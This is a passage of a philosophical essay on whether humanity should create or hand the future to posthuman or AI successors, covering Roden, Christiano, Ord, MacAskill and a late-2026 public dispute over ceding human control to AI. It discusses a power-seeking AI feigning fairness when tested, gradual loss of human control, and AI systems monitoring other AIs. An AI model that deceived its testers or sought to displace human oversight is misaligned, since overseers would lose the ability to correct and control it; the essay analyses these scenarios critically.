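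This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a good beyond our understanding can't be good for us. But Lewis's condition of perfect acquaintance runs into Paul's problem. If you can only become acquainted with a posthuman experience by becoming posthuman, and this gives you new preferences, your verdict will show what the new mind wants but may not show anything about the dispositions you started with. Bostrom's argument therefore works best for changes that teach people something and leave the rest of their character unchanged, as a musical education more or less does. It works worst for becoming a swarm with no self, because there would be no one to give a verdict.

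Bostrom recognizes part of this difficulty, allowing that some ways of being might be so different from ours that nobody could reach them and remain the same person. He expects people to survive large additions to their abilities more easily than losses such as brain damage, and notes that we can care about things other than our own survival.

His argument also gives us no way to identify which posthuman goods we already value. Some posthuman lives might be wonderful by our own standards and others horrible, and we might be unable to tell which beforehand. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) goes further and rejects the general claim that posthumanity would be better than present humanity. He regards this claim as central to the case for directing our own evolution.

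Søren Holm (2016) concludes in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* that it is close to impossible to assess whether a posthuman future is ethically desirable. That seems fair for the future as a whole, because an overall verdict would require us to count the successors, say what is good for each of them and find somebody who could compare their lives with ours.

We may still be able to condemn some futures without reaching an overall verdict on them. Bostrom imagines someone instantly and painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with six billion very similar people. He says this would be wrong because it would kill six billion people against their will, and that the replacements don't make it acceptable. A reader can agree without evaluating the replacements' lives. The same objection would apply to successors who killed us to take our place, even if we couldn't judge their lives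 at all.

### What might carry over

Vinge expected some notions of ethics to survive. He saw the new era as part of a tradition of change and cooperation that might be older than life, and he thought minds need never lose much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory.

Thin moral principles, which assume very little about the minds they apply to, are the most likely to survive. One such principle is that causing suffering without a good reason is wrong. If the engineer's copies had spent their hour in agony, there would have been 1,000 hours of agony however many people we counted. The same principle covers part of what Vinge feared most. He imagined minds about as capable as ours working as components of larger ones, some used only to process signals. We could object to their suffering without any new ethics. But the principle wouldn't apply if they were perfectly content, and we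 would have to decide whether such a narrow life was still bad for them.

Cooperation may be another source of shared principles. Danaher mentions Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues' theory that all moral systems combine solutions to seven basic problems of cooperation. Any minds that have different aims and depend on one another will face such problems, such as how to divide something they all want. But this gives successors a reason to deal fairly only with those they need, and they may not need us. Problems of cooperation would also not arise for a mind that had merged with all its neighbours.

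People have also revised moral concepts that technology made inadequate. Before mechanical ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity all stopped within minutes of one another, so doctors rarely had to decide which one determined death. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes how ventilators created patients who were dead by the standard of brain activity but alive by the standard of heartbeat. Neither doctors nor families knew how to treat them, and people responded by introducing the concept of brain death. Copying a mind would similarly separate things that have always gone together in the idea of a person, and lawyers might respond by inventing separate terms for a voter, a debtor and a victim.

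Reproductive autonomy is another case like brain death. According to *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), its moral implications took shape alongside new medical technology. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, study the early pregnancy test and the contraceptive pill, and argue that such technologies are disruptive partly because they leave people uncertain about what is right. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list ways technology changes morality, including giving people new options, making decisions easier or harder, and making new relationships possible, all of which copying and merging minds would do.

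Danaher finds that values change in three ways: people widen or narrow the circle of beings who matter morally, add or remove things they value, or rank those things differently. Both ideas and material conditions drive these changes. For example, countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution had begun, and he suggests this was probably no accident, since machines had removed some of the need for forced labour. People usually regard a wider moral circle as progress, but Danaher sees no guarantee that it will keep widening. Successors could revise their moral concepts successfully and still exclude us from moral concern.

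Successors might also revise moral concepts too fast for us to follow. Ventilators created one new kind of patient, and people still argue about brain death more than half a century later. A town of emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could fit that much argument into about three weeks.

The philosopher Tim Christie argued that the morality of a fully merged society would be so different from ours that it is hard to imagine. Danaher and Petersen reply that only the most extreme kind of hivemind is that alien. A gradual change toward it might be easier to trust, because people could justify each small step by the values they held at the time, even if they ended up somewhere radically different.

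The weakness of this reply is that whoever judged the tenth step would already have taken nine, and might be as unreliable as the vampires. The same problem arises when we judge human moral history. Most Europeans now reject attitudes to slavery and torture that were common in the 1700s, but they judge by values that the change itself produced. We have better evidence than hindsight that abolishing slavery was progress, because enslaved people objected at the time and gave reasons that their owners could have understood. It would be easier to trust a change in successors' values if people who had not yet changed could understand the reasons for it.

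## How to decide about successors we cannot yet evaluate

People may have to decide whether to create successors before anyone can say whether the successors' lives would be worth living. Roden argues that we face a dilemma, the posthuman impasse. Our technology may create posthumans, and the results could range from wonderful to the rapid extinction of humanity, so we seem to have a duty to assess them, which he calls accounting. If posthumans are very unlike us, accounting may be impossible. We could instead plan only for humans and their modestly enhanced relatives, which he calls discounting, but he argues that this would be irresponsible when so much is at stake.

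Roden's example is Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents run an economy too fast for any conscious person to follow and grind up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. Stross can make this future bad because he invented it, but Roden says real observers couldn't assume that a world with posthumans and no humans was worse than a world with humans and no posthumans. They could still condemn the killing but be unsure whether anything the agents did afterwards had any value.

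If there were a human essence, we could judge each route to posthumanity by which essential properties it removed, such as the capacity for moral choice. Roden compares this to negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not. He rejects the method because he doubts that there is a human essence, but the method may not need one. A drug that destroyed people's ability to make choices would be bad for them even if that ability weren't essential to being human. The stronger objection is that the method counts only losses, while a posthuman might also gain something we can't imagine.

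### Creating posthumans in order to judge them

Roden's own solution depends on the idea that disconnection is "diachronically emergent". This means that it results from a process whose outcome nobody can work out from the starting point, so people can learn the outcome only by letting the process run. His argument has four steps:

1. We have an interest in accounting for posthumans.
2. Nobody can predict the morally important features of a disconnection before it happens.
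3. Once one has happened, people can study it and predict others of the same type.
4. We therefore have an interest in helping posthumans to emerge, or in becoming posthuman ourselves, where this would make them easier to understand.

To support the second step, Roden points to the nineteenth-century logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege. Programming languages are built on their work, but no forecaster of the time could have guessed that such an abstract subject would change the world. He sees no reason to think we are any better at forecasting. The example works well for unplanned discoveries but less well when people deliberately build a particular kind of mind, because an emulation of someone who hates cruelty would at least begin by hating cruelty.

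The obvious objection is that disconnection might go terribly wrong. Under the precautionary principle, anyone proposing something that could cause great harm must show that it won't. If Roden is right that nobody can predict a disconnection, nobody can show this, so the principle seems to forbid the only way of accounting for posthumans.

Roden replies that the strictest version of the principle forbids too much. It rules out any technology whose long-run effects are uncertain, and also giving technology up, because we depend on it and the effects of doing without it are uncertain too. A sensible version would require reasonable evidence of harm before people restrict a technology. But evidence about a disconnection won't exist until the technology is nearly able to cause one. Roden concludes that we have to put ourselves in a position to see the danger, and that trying to create posthumans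 is compatible with reasonable caution.

He is right about the strictest version, but his reply doesn't fully support his conclusion. It gives us a reason to develop the technology until we can recognise the danger, but not to go past that point. A virologist may need to keep a dangerous virus in a sealed laboratory to study it, but she doesn't need to let it spread. Other versions of the principle also fall between the two he considers, such as one that requires more evidence for irreversible steps.

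### Whether the judgement would come too late

We wanted to evaluate posthumans so that we could decide whether to create them. If we have to create them first, the evaluation comes too late for that decision, although it might help with later ones.

Suppose some kind of posthuman has a 60% chance of turning out well, which would be worth 100 units, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, which would cost 200. If people create these posthumans and can't undo it, the expected value is

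0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so they shouldn't go ahead. Now suppose they can run a trial and stop it if it goes badly, at a cost of only 10. The expected value becomes

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56.

People learn exactly the same thing in both cases, but only in the trial can they do anything about it.

Roden's definition makes such a trial almost impossible, because nothing has disconnected from the human network if people can end the trial by cutting off the electricity. People could still learn how a greatly altered mind thinks and whether it enjoys its life, but their most important question would be how it would treat them once it no longer needed them, and they couldn't be sure of the answer.

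Roden's argument works better when a step is irreversible only for the people who take it. If Rees's settlers on Mars turned themselves into posthumans, people on Earth could watch the results for a century before deciding whether to follow. The settlers would have to take the risk without that evidence. This assumes that the settlers would stay on Mars. Their children would also have to live with a decision they had no part in.

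An irreversible step can be a loss even if it turns out as planned. Chin and colleagues count the ability to keep changing one's goals as part of being in control. A society that got exactly the successors it wanted, but could never change its mind about them, would have given up that ability.

### Making way for a worthy successor

Some people would accept humanity's replacement if the successors were good enough. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, host Daniel Faggella asks which posthuman minds would deserve to steer the future. Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that design their own successors. He thinks the loss of our species would matter less than wasting the chance of a far more varied and capable future. The episode's title adds the condition that we should step aside if the machines are conscious.

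The best argument for this view is that a good life is good whoever lives it. If our successors could live richer lives than ours and be vastly more numerous, it seems petty to stand in their way because they aren't human. Many parents hope their children will surpass them, and we could hope the same for our successors.

A conscious being has a claim to our concern, but consciousness alone doesn't entitle it to be in charge, as human tyrants show. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so we might hand the future to minds that feel nothing. If there is room for both biological and artificial minds, our successors could flourish without our stepping aside.

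In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly distinguishes how we should treat an AI from whether it would be a good successor. He uses "unaligned" to mean that an AI isn't trying to do what we want. He calls such an AI a good successor if it would be reasonable to build it and hand it the world. An AI that can suffer may deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible successor.

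Christiano's question matters because, if it proves very hard to make AI want what we want, people might still be able to make one whose different aims they could accept. He suggests that a mind's willingness to treat us well if our positions were reversed could count in its favour. This standard is attractive because it doesn't require the mind to like what we like, but it is hard to test because a mind that wanted power would promise to be fair. Researchers might have to give it the choice of whether to treat us well in a simulation that it couldn't tell from reality.

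The main problem with the fallback is that it may be no easier than the original plan. To approve of aims that differ from ours, we would have to know what they were and what a much more capable mind would do to achieve them.

### Loyalty to human beings

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake even to ask whether humanity deserves its place. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argued that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. People can therefore put humans first because they are human themselves, without claiming that humans rank highest on some cosmic scale.

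Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are removed. A person who cares only about the greatest good might have to agree and help them. Williams thought the right question to ask that person was "Which side are you on?"

Williams's example shows how someone can admire a possible successor and still refuse to make way for it. The philosopher Peter Singer objected that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, to stop anyone wondering whether their own side is right. Williams had argued that racism is different, because racists usually feel they need to support their preference with false claims about other people, whereas "she's a human being" seems to be a good reason by itself. This probably describes how most people think, but it doesn't show that they are right.

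Loyalty is also harder to apply to successors than to aliens. If your sister became an emulation, you might well feel she was still on your side, whatever you thought about humanity.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far above anything humans can now achieve. He argues that some experiences are valuable to us because of the kind of creature we are, so greater abilities might not make up for losing them. For example, someone who could run a marathon in ten minutes would get little out of running one with her friends.

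According to Roden, Agar draws the line between humans and posthumans as biologists do between many species, where two populations can no longer interbreed. Roden objects that genetic engineers could move genes across that line, and that it means little for beings that don't reproduce sexually. A larger difficulty is that Agar's argument also applies to posthumans. If experiences are valuable relative to a kind of creature, posthumans would have as much reason to stay posthuman as we have to stay human. Agar gives people a good reason not to transform themselves, but a weaker reason to object if somebody builds an entirely new mind that enjoys being what it is.

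Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, recently defended loyalty. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, Ball argued that people built civilisation and are therefore entitled to go on running it. He said AI systems might join the conversation, but it would remain a human one. The Salient shares his conclusion but objects that he never says what makes human life worth defending. Williams would have answered that loyalty needs no such defence. Ball's appeal to history has a different weakness, because after a few centuries in which machines did most of the building, the same argument could entitle them to run civilisation.

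### Waiting before an irreversible choice

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would put off the decision. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that would permanently ruin its prospects, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the long reflection.

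Waiting to decide would put very little of the universe out of our reach. As space expands, we lose the chance to reach some galaxies, but each year we lose less than a billionth of those we could still get to. Over ten thousand years of thinking, we would lose less than one part in a hundred thousand. This estimate leaves out the people who would suffer or die in the meantime, although people could still cure diseases while they reflect.

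MacAskill gives a further reason for care in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series. He multiplies the chance that civilisation survives by how good its future will be if it does. Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of survival, and its future if it survives will be only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, 36 times as large.

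The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument matters to anyone choosing successors. MacAskill thinks that a rich, peaceful and contented civilisation could still miss most of what it might have achieved because of a single moral mistake, such as being wrong about which digital minds matter. If people made that mistake when designing their successors, there might be nobody left to notice it.

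Hanson calls the long reflection a terrible idea, because preventing irreversible change everywhere would take something like a world government, which might then never allow change. The proposal therefore shares the dangers of Bostrom's single decision-maker. MacAskill himself doubts that people would agree on the right values if they just had time to think. In one essay, he and Fin Moorhouse put some of their hope in bargaining between people who still disagree.

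If Roden is right that the important features of posthuman life appear only once posthumans exist, philosophers could reflect for ten thousand years and improve their arguments without gaining any new evidence. A long reflection would therefore need experiments, and a way to run them without committing everybody to the result.

### Moving in small steps

People could also move towards successors gradually, so that each generation creates only minds that it can understand and judge. Each generation would learn from the last step before taking the next.

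Even if each generation can understand the next, the first might not understand the hundredth at all. Languages varied this way between Portugal and southern Italy a few centuries ago. People in each village along the route could talk to people in the next, but a farmer at one end couldn't have understood a farmer at the other.

Values could drift in the same way. Suppose each generation accepts successors whose values differ from its own by one unit. If the changes go in random directions, they partly cancel out, and after 100 generations the typical distance from the starting point is about √100 = 10 units. If competition pushes every change in the same direction, the distance is 100 units. In both cases, each generation would have approved of the next. Ball warns in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his views and not the company's, that people could reach an outcome they dislike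 "even if we made wise decisions at every step along the way".

Suppose each generation confirms that the next won't kill anyone who wants to live and will make the same two checks on its own successors. If no check ever fails, the thousandth generation won't kill anyone who wants to live either, even though the first generation can't understand anything else about it. Checks do sometimes fail, however, and the table shows the chance that none has failed after a given number of steps, if failures are independent.

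| Chance of failure at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A check that works 99% of the time would probably fail at least once in the first hundred steps. The rule's meaning also has to stay the same, because a later generation might follow its exact wording after deciding that unaltered humans no longer counted as "anyone".

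Older generations could help with both problems if they stayed around. Unaltered people could talk directly to minds three or five steps ahead instead of relying on a report from the minds just ahead of them. When they could no longer follow those minds' reasons, everyone would know that the gap had grown too wide, and they could pause. These conversations would take time, and a community of fast emulations could pass through a generation in nine days, so the older minds would need the power to slow the succession down.

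Small steps therefore require worldwide restraint, as the long reflection does, but less of it, because change can continue. They also produce evidence that reflection alone would not. They seem the most promising response to Roden's impasse, as long as each step stays reversible until people who haven't taken it have had a chance to object.

### The public dispute of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, religious leaders, politicians and AI executives were arguing in public about whether people should ever hand power to AI. On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI experts at the Vatican that "Machines are tools, not persons", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He said that AI systems have no experiences and don't know from within what love or responsibility means. He opposed giving them legal personhood because anyone they harmed would have to confront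 a "faceless entity" instead of a responsible human being. He added that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human oversight. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports him saying that the ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions to put them into practice.

His point about responsibility is a good one for today's AI systems, whether or not they feel anything, because companies would be glad to blame their software. His point about experience may not apply to every successor, since an emulation would remember falling in love and would insist that it still knew what love was.

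On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing is irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once evidence shows they are safer than human drivers. Mills cited unnamed sources for these views, and past public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including one about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both recently spoken against giving up human control.

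The comparison with cars supports less than it seems to. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination and can get out.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, he points out that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he says, people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency, whether to an autocrat or to an AI. He distinguishes governing from tasks such as designing a cancer drug, and says his views on automating tasks are mixed. For example, he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

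*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks, although he did answer one about autonomous weapons. Both accounts may be true, since a chief executive can reject a view that some of his employees hold.

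Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, but delegating enough tasks to machines can amount to letting them govern. Ball fears the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which competition leads one company after another to leave its decisions to machines, until humanity has lost control without anyone having proposed it.

According to the argument from autocracy, it is wrong to rule over people without their consent, however well the rulers decide. Amodei doesn't mention that, by the same argument, it would be just as wrong for humans to rule over successors for ever if those successors were people. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Chin and colleagues cite, makes the related point that control isn't always good, since slavery is a form of control. Whether this matters for a given machine depends on whether the Pope is right about that machine.

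In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times column, Ezra Klein tests how much people care about control for its own sake. He asks whether Americans would press a button that brought them great wealth, new medicines and little need to work, but made China permanently supreme and so far ahead that Americans could barely follow events.

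Many Americans would probably refuse. But most people already live in countries that don't dominate the world, and Norwegians seem to manage well enough, because they still govern Norway. Losing dominance might be bearable if people kept the right to run their own affairs, and much worse if their successors could take that right away.

Nearly everyone quoted in the dispute opposed a handover, but few explained how to avoid one. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. He discusses a proposal by the researcher Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Moving in small steps would face the same problem.

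On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under the proposed compact, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers managed the risks. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. It also reports that Donald Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails in September. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, may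 therefore not join the compact.

The institute's warning is a good reason to insist on human control now, while people know so little about the successors they would be handing power to. It is a weaker reason to insist on it "always", because that would also bind people who had lived beside successors for two hundred years and knew far more about them. A treaty could instead require human control for thirty years and then let the people alive then vote on whether to renew it.
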